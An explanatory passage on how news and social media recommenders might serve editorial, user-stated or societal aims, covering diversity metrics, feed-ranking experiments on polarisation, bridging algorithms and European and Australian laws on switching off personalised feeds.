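The staff mostly read the graphs correctly but didn't trust themselves to act on them. Vrijenhoek concludes that building a newsroom's values into a recommender is a necessary first step but may not make it benefit society. No readers took part in the workshops, and a commercial tabloid's staff are unlikely to suggest measures that would cost it revenue.

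### Public broadcasters and public value

Public broadcasters have more reason to look beyond clicks, but they don't agree on what to look for instead. Vrijenhoek and colleagues interviewed staff of Dutch public service media about diversity and counted 35 dimensions of it, and no two people built a diverse list in quite the same way.

Some broadcasters ask people to judge each item instead. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025) describes two systems already in use. At Swedish Radio, journalists label whether their own stories serve the broadcaster's public service goals, and the recommender takes the labels into account. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO uses an app to ask thousands of people every day about the public value of what they have watched. It turns their answers into a score, which its recommender weighs along with other signals.

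The Swedish system lets people who know the work decide, but they have an interest in how prominent it is. NPO's system uses ratings from the public, but only for programmes people chose to watch, so a valuable documentary that few people found gets few ratings.

To get round this, Meese and Herbertson propose collecting a month of articles from a popular Australian news site, sorting them into clusters by features such as how famous the people in the headline are, and sampling from every cluster. A nationally representative panel would then rate the sampled articles for personal interest and importance to society. A model trained on the ratings would score new articles, and the recommender could use the scores to re-rank its lists.

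Asking both questions is a good idea because it separates what people want to read from what they think others should be able to find. But the researchers had not yet run the survey when they published the plan. They also choose the definition of public interest that the panel uses. The model uses headlines, authors and pictures rather than whole articles, so it could learn to reward stories that merely look important.

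### What happens when readers get diverse lists

Experiments with readers only modestly support the larger hopes about diverse news. Mattis and colleagues (2025) tested whether news lists built around activation and alternative voices would increase tolerance, political participation and support for policies. According to Meese and Herbertson, the effects were limited, and readers had "limited appetite" for the more extreme versions of a critical recommender.

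Heitz and colleagues (2022) got more encouraging results in an earlier experiment with their own news app. They found that readers valued politically diverse recommendations about as much as ones matched to their preferences. Readers of the diverse selection were also more tolerant of opposing views, especially if they were conservative. However, people who agree to try a researcher's app may be more open-minded than a newspaper's usual readers, and they are not customers the newspaper could lose.

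Together, the experiments suggest that people will accept some added variety but that it does not reliably change their attitudes. This is a problem for a publisher that promises to make its readers more tolerant. A publisher that only wants readers to know what others think has a goal that is easier to achieve and defend.

### Steering a model towards an editorial target

A publisher that has chosen a target still has to make its recommender meet it. *D-RDW* (2025) builds lists by following random paths through a network of readers and articles, then enforces the shares of topics or viewpoints that editors have set. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) adds other perspectives earlier, when the system retrieves candidate articles, much as Pinterest did with skin tones.

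Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, adjust a model that a publisher already has, without retraining it. Their method, NAILS, finds the share of attention the model gives each category across all readers and corrects every article's probability:

new probability ∝ old probability × (target share of its category ÷ model's current share)

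The new probabilities are then scaled to add up to 1. "Label shift" is the assumption that the overall shares of the categories change while the pattern of who reads what within each category stays the same.

Suppose a model gives 50 per cent of its weight to entertainment, 30 per cent to sport and 20 per cent to news, but the editors want 30, 30 and 40 per cent. The table shows the effect on two readers who can each choose from one article of each kind.

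| Article | Correction | Typical reader | Football fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | × 0.6 | 50% → 30% | 10% → 6% |
| Sport | × 1 | 30% → 30% | 85% → 84% |
| News | × 2 | 20% → 40% | 5% → 10% |

News doubles for both readers, but the sports fan still gets mostly sport. NAILS therefore moves the totals towards the target while preserving much of each reader's taste. It would do little to increase commonality, which depends on the reader who sees least.

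Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on Ekstra Bladet's data with two targets. It predicted clicks slightly better than the unadjusted model when the target was based on the mix of articles that editors had made available, but accuracy generally fell when all categories had equal shares. The improvement with the editorial target suggests that the original model's recommendations had moved away from both the editors' mix and what readers wanted. However, that target reflects only the mix of categories, not which stories the editors thought important.

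NAILS moved the overall mix towards the editors' target but changed individual lists little. The average distance between a reader's top ten and the target fell only from 3.80 to 3.42. CaliRec, an older method that rebuilds each list to fit the target, cut it to 0.50. A participatory publisher that wants everyone to see some politics would do better with CaliRec. NAILS suits a publisher that is mainly concerned with its overall output, and it runs faster. Two of the researchers work for Ekstra Bladet's owner. The tests used records of past clicks, so the effect on live readers is still unknown.

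### The autonomy objection

Someone who came for football and is shown an explainer about pensions can fairly object that they didn't ask for it. Helberger quotes the media scholar Jesper Strömbäck, who says that expecting everybody to keep up with the news is "to demand too much". Journalists are also not always good judges of what other people need to know. Even for a good cause, a nudge that works only because readers don't notice it is close to manipulation.

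The usual reply is that every page needs some order, and editors have always included stories that readers didn't ask for. A reader can scroll past the pensions article as easily as they could turn a page. This is a good answer for a shared front page or a mixed list, because everyone can still get to the football coverage.

It doesn't work so well for the deliberative recommender. To challenge Petra's opinion of the wind farm, the system has to infer that opinion and keep a record of it, which no printed newspaper did. Helberger warns that people need some privacy to try out ideas, and that constant tracking can discourage them from reading freely. Vrijenhoek calls it "undesirable at best and unlawful at worst" for recommenders to predict readers' ethnicity or sexual orientation in order to show them people like themselves.

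A publisher can avoid most of this by showing everyone both sides of an argument, which requires no profile of the reader. It can also explain why an article appears and let readers adjust the selection or choose between several recommenders. These controls need careful design. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) tested a recommender that some readers could adjust directly, and warns that drastic changes can overpower the rest of the system and produce unexpected results. Still, a diverse list doesn't violate the autonomy of readers who chose it, as long as anyone who doesn't want it can return to their usual football news.

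### Left, right and what the data leave out

A list can also be diverse along the wrong dimension. Møller Hartley and Petrucci, in *Diversifying for Democracy* (2024), reviewed 57 articles on diversity in news recommenders and found that researchers mostly reduced it to a range of topics or a left-right scale. A left-right scale captures little of a dispute between language communities, or between a city and the surrounding countryside. People on the left could easily disagree about Petra's wind farm, with some supporting it because of the climate and others opposing it because of the birds.

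The data that researchers share make this worse. van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) found 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender, and 57 per cent of them used MIND, the MSN News dataset. MIND covers six weeks in autumn 2019 and has no labels for viewpoints. Only about 30 per cent of its articles are news, and nearly half of those are about the United States. None of the four most popular datasets covers a major election, when a recommender's choices arguably matter most. A method that does well on such data may predict what Americans clicked in 2019 but be useless for informing voters in a country with ten parties.

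Publishers don't run their sites on these datasets, which partly answers the objection. Ekstra Bladet took its algorithms from published research but trained them on its own readers and articles. Editors can also use any categories they choose with measures such as RADio's. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) uses frames, meaning the angle from which an article presents an issue, such as its cost or its effect on public health. Unlike party labels, frames would separate the climate argument from the one about birds.

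But somebody still has to identify the frames or viewpoints, and van Drunen and Vrijenhoek found no ready-made software that does so reliably. They argue that European governments should help pay for better public datasets, because the European Convention on Human Rights makes states the ultimate guarantors of media diversity. Recent EU laws on access to data don't cover this use. One new dataset would not be enough, since the groups and disputes that matter differ between countries and change over time. Nobody at Ekstra Bladet wanted the job of keeping the categories up to date, but a publisher that wants them to suit its own society will have to do it itself.

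## Social media feeds: clicks, stated wishes and effects on society

A newspaper's recommender chooses among articles that journalists wrote and editors checked. A social media feed ranks whatever people post, including insults and rumours, so its ranking has much more influence on the tone of what users see. Platforms have mostly ranked posts by predicted engagement. X, for example, uses a weighted sum of predicted likes, replies and other reactions.

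Researchers have also tried targeting what users say they want to see, or what somebody judges to be good for society. In most of this research, "good for society" means less hostility between political parties.

### One feed ranked three ways

Suppose Rosa's feed has room for two of these four invented posts. "Approval" is the share of people on each side of politics who would say the post is worth seeing.

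| Post | Chance that Rosa reacts | Does she want more like it? | Approval on her side | Approval on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at her own party | 12% | No | 5% | 70% |
| Insult aimed at the party she opposes | 10% | Yes | 70% | 5% |
| Neighbours clearing a flooded street | 8% | Yes | 60% | 60% |
| Calm case for the other party's housing plan | 3% | Indifferent | 45% | 65% |

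Ranking by engagement picks the two insults. Ranking by Rosa's answers keeps the insult she enjoys, drops the one that annoys her and adds the neighbours. Ranking by approval from both sides picks the neighbours and the housing plan, and is the only one of the three to include an argument from people she disagrees with.

### The Twitter audit

A feed can contain many angry posts because the algorithm favours them or because the user follows angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, separated these causes on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Users then answered questions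 about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

The table shows how the tweets Twitter picked differed from the latest ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings of the latest tweets varied.

| What users rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| How partisan the tweet was | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
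| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see more such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wish to see more such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average tweet that Twitter picked angrier than about 68 per cent of the latest tweets. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations.

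Overall, users slightly preferred Twitter's selection, so engagement was a tolerable guide to their taste, though a poor one in politics. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement ranking, and the company could easily have taken this as proof that they liked it.

The comparison is good evidence that the algorithm added hostility beyond what people had chosen by following accounts. It is weaker evidence of lasting harm, because users reported their feelings right after reading each tweet. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall. The results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, answered the questions about the tweets' content, so the findings don't depend on how these particular users read the tweets.

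### A feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to simulate a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random.

This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing tweets by the other side, including attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Like Rosa, users had mostly asked for less abuse aimed at themselves. Milli and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side.

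Stated preferences don't always favour people's own group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and others, where ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own race or religion than ranking by stated preference did. People may favour their own race unintentionally but their own party deliberately, in which case asking them to reflect would correct only the racial bias.

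The simulation had only 20 tweets to choose from. Engagement-based ranking had selected about half of them, and polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to opponents, the feed had far less hostility and no more tweets from the reader's own side than the original feeds. A platform could therefore follow what users say they want and apply a social aim only where they have no clear preference.

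### What young adults reacted to and what they wanted

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) looked at news posts in more detail with a small group of Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, based on how much they wanted such posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources but reacted to them no more often than to posts from low-quality ones, such as conspiracy pages.

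The study can't show how common this gap is, because it included only people who had reacted to a low-quality post but gave that kind of post no more than one coin. Four people who didn't meet this test were excluded. The test was also easy to meet, since ten coins split evenly among eight posts is only 1.25 each.

The 20 people who were also interviewed then arranged a feed from 15 posts for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. They put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds were less similar to a ranking by total engagement than random orders were. One participant called the engagement ranking a "war zone".

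These feeds mixed sources from left and right about as much as the engagement ranking did, so Kim and colleagues suggest that following stated preferences need not create echo chambers. The two studies asked different questions, which may explain why this finding seems to contradict the Twitter audit. Twitter users said what they wanted for themselves, while the young adults decided what somebody else ought to see, from posts that the researchers had deliberately balanced. People may well want balance for others and agreement for themselves, and researchers can get either answer depending on how they word the question.

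Four of the 20 built something close to an engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which sources were reliable. Asking people whether they want accurate news therefore can't replace checking its accuracy.

In a larger study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared these values with the users' feeds. According to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that matched them, apparently because people react more to what they disagree with. This fits the Twitter audit, though people can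 still choose to read posts that clash with their values.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

The third target, a feed's effect on society, needs a different kind of test because users' opinions of the feed don't measure that effect. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removing reshared posts, had no detectable effect on how polarised they were.

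In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) suspected that what a post says matters more than who wrote it. Sources on either political side can be calm or vicious. The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted X's For You feed before the user saw it, so they didn't need the company's permission. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, including support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile.

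The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the American presidential campaign, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. The feeds changed only for the last seven days. One trial moved hostile posts down the feeds of half its participants, who could still find them by scrolling far enough. A separate trial added hostile posts to the feeds of half its participants. Everyone rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

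| Trial | Exposure to hostile posts | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 91% lower | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | 23% higher | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. But the effects went in opposite directions, as the theory predicted, and short surveys inside the feed found slightly larger effects. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while using X, though these differences had disappeared by the final survey. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

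Piccardi and colleagues compare the change, two degrees out of 100, with about three years of growing dislike between Democrats and Republicans. That comparison makes the change sound larger than it is, and the experiment can't show that the effect would last even three weeks.

The effect on engagement is less clear. An early version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reported no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the version published in *Science* reported that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they reacted to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw. A platform funded by advertisers would probably consider this drop in use a loss.

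### Bridging and Community Notes

A feed can select posts that people on different sides approve of, instead of hiding hostile posts. This approach is called bridging, and the simplest way to do it is to multiply the groups' approval scores together instead of averaging them.

| Post | Approval in group A | Approval in group B | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite of one side | 95% | 35% | 65% | 0.33 |
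| Liked by both | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

The first post wins on the average and loses on the product. The reason is that for any two numbers:

product = average² − (half the gap between them)²

The first post has an average of 0.65 and a half-gap of 0.30, so its product is 0.4225 − 0.09, or about 0.33. The second has no gap, so nothing is subtracted. Commonality, the measure of shared musical experience, uses multiplication for the same reason. A post that divides the groups can still win. The first would do so narrowly if group B's approval of it rose from 35 to 38 per cent.

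The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes on X, where users write notes that add context to misleading posts and other users rate how helpful each note is. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues described the basic method in 2022, when the system was called Birdwatch. It predicts each rating as:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

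The system infers viewpoints from past ratings, so users don't have to declare their politics. A note's helpfulness score rises when both sides like it, because viewpoint can't explain those ratings. If only one side likes it, the viewpoint term accounts for the pattern and the score stays low. This makes it hard for one side to push through notes by voting together, but an accurate note may never appear if one side consistently rejects it.

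Community Notes selects which notes people see but does not change the order of the feed, so it does not show whether bridging would improve a whole feed.

### Five algorithms over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. The team invited other researchers to propose better algorithms, had a panel of experts judge the entries, and tested three of them along with two of its own. Between September 2024 and February 2025, it randomly assigned 9,386 Americans either to keep their usual Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or to have a browser extension change them using one of the five algorithms.

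The main outcome was an index of polarisation, which combined thermometer ratings with how comfortable people would be having friends from the other party.

| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 |
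| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from reliable sources across the political range | −0.044 |

Together, the five algorithms reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the population past about 1 per cent of others. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, as they felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The algorithms had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence.

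The evidence for an effect on polarisation is moderate. The effect passed the usual 5 per cent threshold, but the researchers had ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests of algorithms that had no effect would produce at least one such result about 40 per cent of the time. The finding is more credible because most of the algorithms were designed to reduce polarisation, all five estimates were in the same direction, and the size of the effect is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

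The experiment gives less support to bridging in the strict sense. Only Diverse Approval was designed to find posts that both parties would like, and it relied on a language model's estimate of what average Republicans and Democrats would like, not real votes. It had no significant effect on polarisation by itself. The two "Uprank" algorithms, despite their names, selected for a constructive tone, and a compassionate post can still appeal to only one side.

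On average, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The rise on X suggests that its usual ranking wasn't the best one for keeping people there, so a company can't assume that pursuing a social aim will reduce the time users spend on its platform. Diverse Approval was again the exception and reduced time on X.

Users' reports of good experiences on the platforms fell slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and Challenging Stereotypes removed political posts to make room. Stray, Baker and colleagues don't know which features users disliked, but suggest that negative news or the loss of posts people valued could explain the drop. The algorithm that ranked constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower is the most promising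 of the five, because it reduced polarisation without a significant drop in reported good experiences.

### Fewer posts from the most extreme users

A feed can misrepresent the people on a platform even if it accurately represents their posts. If a tenth of users write half of the political posts, a representative sample of those posts gives them half the space, rather than the tenth they would get if the feed represented users equally. Ranking by engagement can widen this gap, since the most prolific political users are often the angriest.

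An experiment on Bluesky, a rival to X that lets outsiders design feeds, tried to correct for this. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how researchers randomly gave 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement and another showed the newest posts first. The third, called "diversified extremity", ranked posts from people who post unusually often lower, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

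Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. Its users also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and underestimated how much other people disapproved of toxic posts. The diversified feed reduced toxic content and gave its users a more accurate idea of what others found acceptable. After the election, users of the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

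This is a better case for a social aim than the small changes on a feeling thermometer, because it corrects a mistake about what other people think. That doesn't require anyone to decide how warmly Democrats and Republicans should feel about each other. But Bluesky's users lean left, so the same feed might work differently on a platform where the two parties argue more. The feeds also had little effect on what participants posted, liked or shared.

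### Who chooses the aim

All of these feeds depend on somebody's idea of what is good for society. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports an experiment in which a bridging algorithm brought liberals and conservatives closer in some cases, while another made their factual judgements more accurate. Agreement and accuracy are both reasonable aims, but a platform that pursues one may neglect the other.

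Measuring hostility also takes judgement. Piccardi and colleagues count opposition to cooperation between parties as a sign of hostility, but someone may have good reasons to oppose a particular deal. Their rule partly allows for this by moving a post down only if it shows at least four of eight signs. The signs come from published research, and *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) had already turned social scientists' survey measures into a target for ranking. Outsiders can criticise published measures, but publication doesn't give the academics who wrote them a mandate to apply them to everyone.

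Stray, Halevy and colleagues' point that no ranking is neutral also applies to feeds, but it doesn't explain why a company or researchers should choose the aim. Users could choose it themselves. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people set weights on values such as those in the survey of X users, and the system used these weights to rank their feeds. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants managed to build feeds that reflected the values they wanted. The system still has to decide which values a post expresses, and *Whose Values?* (2025) criticises earlier work for assuming that there is one correct answer. Epstein also warns that such a feed could simply echo personal taste. Personal weights let users choose the aim, but this returns to the second target, users' stated wishes, so it can't guarantee any benefit to other people.

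A platform can also choose an aim that few people would object to but measure it badly. Facebook once announced, under the title "Bringing People Closer Together", that its ranking would give more weight to "deeper" engagement such as comments and reactions. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about political opponents were especially likely to draw comments and angry reactions, so the change may have promoted hostility.

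A narrow aim is easier to defend than a broad one. Most people can accept that a feed shouldn't actively promote support for political violence. Making people feel warmer towards a party is more intrusive, since some parties deserve dislike, and users of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge feeds also cooled slightly towards their own party. Those users had agreed to take part in research, so ordinary users of a platform would have a stronger claim to know about the change and to have some say in it.

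### Claims that only a minority supports

Bridging favours posts that both sides already accept, so it could hide a just complaint that most people would rather not hear. In 1961, Gallup found that far more Americans disapproved than approved of the Freedom Riders, who rode buses across the South to challenge racial segregation. A feed that required broad approval would have shown few people the Riders' case.

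How serious this is depends on which groups the system tries to bridge. Suppose a minority makes up 10 per cent of users and the system multiplies the minority's approval by the majority's.

| Post | Minority approval | Majority approval | Approval among all users | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account of discrimination | 90% | 30% | 36% | 0.27 |
| Recipe | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Joke at the minority's expense | 5% | 60% | 54.5% | 0.03 |

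Ranking by total approval puts the joke first and the account of discrimination last. Multiplying reverses the order because it gives the minority's opinion as much weight as the majority's, however small the minority is. Bridging can therefore protect a small group better than a popular vote does.

The protection is limited. If only 10 per cent of the majority approved of the account of discrimination, its product would fall to 0.09 and the recipe would overtake it. The protection also disappears if the system bridges left and right instead. A complaint approved by 65 per cent of the left and 15 per cent of the right scores 0.10, even if nearly everyone in the affected minority supports it. Systems that learn viewpoints from past ratings, as Community Notes does, tend to find the main political divide and may miss smaller groups.

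Bridging can also give users a false picture of public opinion. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* tested simulated feeds in four studies with 7,295 people. Engagement ranking made participants overestimate how often others posted moral and emotional political content. A bridging algorithm reduced such posts but led people to underestimate how common some of them were. A government or an employer might like a feed in which nobody seems angry, but it would leave people with reason to be angry worse off.

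The objection is decisive against bridging as the only rule for a feed, but a platform could use bridging more sparingly. It could apply bridging to political posts from strangers and leave posts from followed accounts where they are, so that a movement can still reach its supporters. It could also reserve some places for reliable reporting, as Add News did, whether or not both sides like it. The critical news recommender would go further and promote the voices that bridging tends to demote. The choice depends heavily on whether a platform thinks its users suffer more from conflict or from some voices going unheard.

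### What short experiments miss

Piccardi and colleagues changed feeds for a week and surveyed people the day after the experiment ended. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for six months, which its researchers think was long enough, because industry experience suggests that people adjust to a new ranking in about three months. But 9,386 people on three huge platforms are too few to change what anyone else posts. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, although people mostly use social media on their phones.

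Politicians, journalists and others who want attention would adapt if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Stray, Baker and colleagues expect this adaptation to increase the benefit, since people would have less reason to post insults. They also cite evidence that less polarised users like and share less polarising posts, which would improve their friends' feeds as well.

The effect could also shrink once people learn that a model rewards compassion and personal stories, because some will add a touching anecdote to the same attack. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) explain that a one-time correction may fail in a system that keeps learning from users' reactions, because the old imbalance can return. They recommend judging both fairness and engagement over a long period. A change that loses some clicks today might make up for them later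 if it keeps users and creators from leaving.

Long-term effects could also have led the Twitter audit to understate how much hostility the ranking causes. The audit compared the algorithm's choices with the latest tweets from accounts people followed, but people may have found those accounts through the algorithm, and the people running them may have learned to write the kind of tweets it promotes.

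The available experiments justify a longer trial more than a permanent change. A platform could introduce a new ranking in only some countries or regions, so that both posters and readers there face the new incentives. It would need to run the trial for at least a year and let outside researchers see the results even if users spent less time on the app.

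## The right to change or switch off a personalised feed

In the social media experiments described so far, someone other than the user usually chose what the feed was for. Lawmakers in Europe and Australia have tried to give users that choice through a right to change how a platform ranks what they see or to switch off personalisation. This avoids having to agree on what is good for society, but a feed then becomes more representative only if its user wants that.

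### Articles 27 and 38 of the Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. A platform that offers several ways of ordering items must let users switch between them at any time, through a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the app where the items appear.

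Article 27 doesn't require platforms to offer a second ranking. Under Article 38, only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including search engines, must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour.

Companies keep a lot of freedom under both articles. The law firm Freshfields points out that they do not have to list every parameter or reveal how they weight each one. For example, X would probably not have had to disclose that its ranking once counted a reply 27 times as heavily as a like.

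Article 38 also lets the company decide what replaces the personalised list. The newest posts from followed accounts would qualify, but so would a list of the most popular videos in the country, which is roughly what TikTok offers. Someone who switches to that list sees what the majority likes instead of videos matched to their own taste. While the European Parliament was debating the law, the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19 asked for "exposure diversity" as well as user choice in *EU regulation of recommender systems in the Digital Services Act*. Articles 27 and 38 provide the choice but set no standard for diversity.

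### Bits of Freedom against Meta

In September 2025, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Both apps already had feeds without profiling, but these were hard to find, and the apps went back to the personalised version whenever someone reopened them or moved to another section. Dutch parliamentary elections were a few weeks away, so the organisation used a fast procedure for urgent cases.

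The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October 2025 that Meta was breaking the DSA. In *Ineffective by design*, Fabbri (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that users who have to make the same choice "again and again" suffer "choice fatigue", which infringes their autonomy. The court also did not accept that someone who moves from one section of an app to another has, by doing so, chosen to bring back the personalised feed.

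The court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice of feed in place after they changed sections or closed the app, and to make the option without profiling easy to reach where it was hidden, such as on Facebook's home page and in its short videos, called Reels. Both orders applied only to users in the Netherlands (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). Meta had two weeks to comply and would then owe €100,000 for each day it failed to do so, up to €5 million.

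Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months, and also that they should apply only until the election, which was less than a month away. It won a delay until the end of the year and, by its own account, made the changes on 6 January 2026, though about 4 per cent of users had to wait until mid-March. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. The court rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that the small downward arrow marking Instagram's feed menu was too obscure. It also set aside the organisation's complaint that users lost some of the app's functions when they chose the other feed, because the organisation had not requested an order on that point.

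Checking Meta's compliance took months. Bits of Freedom describes in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) how Meta introduced the changes in stages and showed different designs to different users. When testers saw the wrong screen, they couldn't tell whether they had found a breach, a bug or an experiment. By August the organisation believed Meta was complying with all the orders.

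The ruling came from a preliminary procedure and does not settle what the DSA means. Meta says it will contest the substance in full proceedings, and it has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. In March 2026 the campaign network EDRi (2026) made a similar complaint about YouTube, arguing that its option without profiling is counter-intuitive and hard to reach.

### Australia's "My Feed, My Way"

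Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. Most of it requires online services to prevent foreseeable harm. The government gave the name "My Feed, My Way" to the part about feeds, which lets people aged 16 and over choose whether their main feed shows recommended posts or only posts from accounts they follow. (Younger teenagers can't hold accounts on the main platforms.)

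Press reports describe the choice in two ways that would have different effects. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, writes that users will be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds, which suggests that personalisation stays on until someone turns it off. According to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026), platforms must send new and existing users a notification asking them to choose their default feed. Teach Us Consent, which campaigned for personalised feeds to be off unless people asked for them, considers the notification consistent with that aim.

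How much the notification matters will depend partly on which feed people get if they ignore it, whether the platform may recommend one of the options and how often it may ask again. The draft law required "user empowerment tools" without specifying them. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) gives no date for the law to take effect. It reports that the maximum penalty rose during negotiations from 109 million Australian dollars to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue, and that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

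### The European Commission's case against TikTok

A right to switch feeds does little for people who stay with the personalised one. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has challenged the personalised feed itself in a case against TikTok. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, it objects that the more someone interacts with videos about subjects such as sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends.

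Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because they were concerned with the effect of seeing hundreds in a row. They also concluded that TikTok's controls don't work well, since refreshing the feed helped only briefly and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users explicitly ask for, instead of on signals such as viewing time.

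TikTok does not yet have to change its feed. The European Commission has issued only preliminary findings, which set out its case before it reaches a decision, although the headline of Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) sounds like an order. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply, and has called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its global annual revenue.

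The findings concern the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that this duty comes from Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA and is separate from the rules on user choice. A platform could therefore offer a good feed without profiling and still break the law because of the risks its personalised feed creates.

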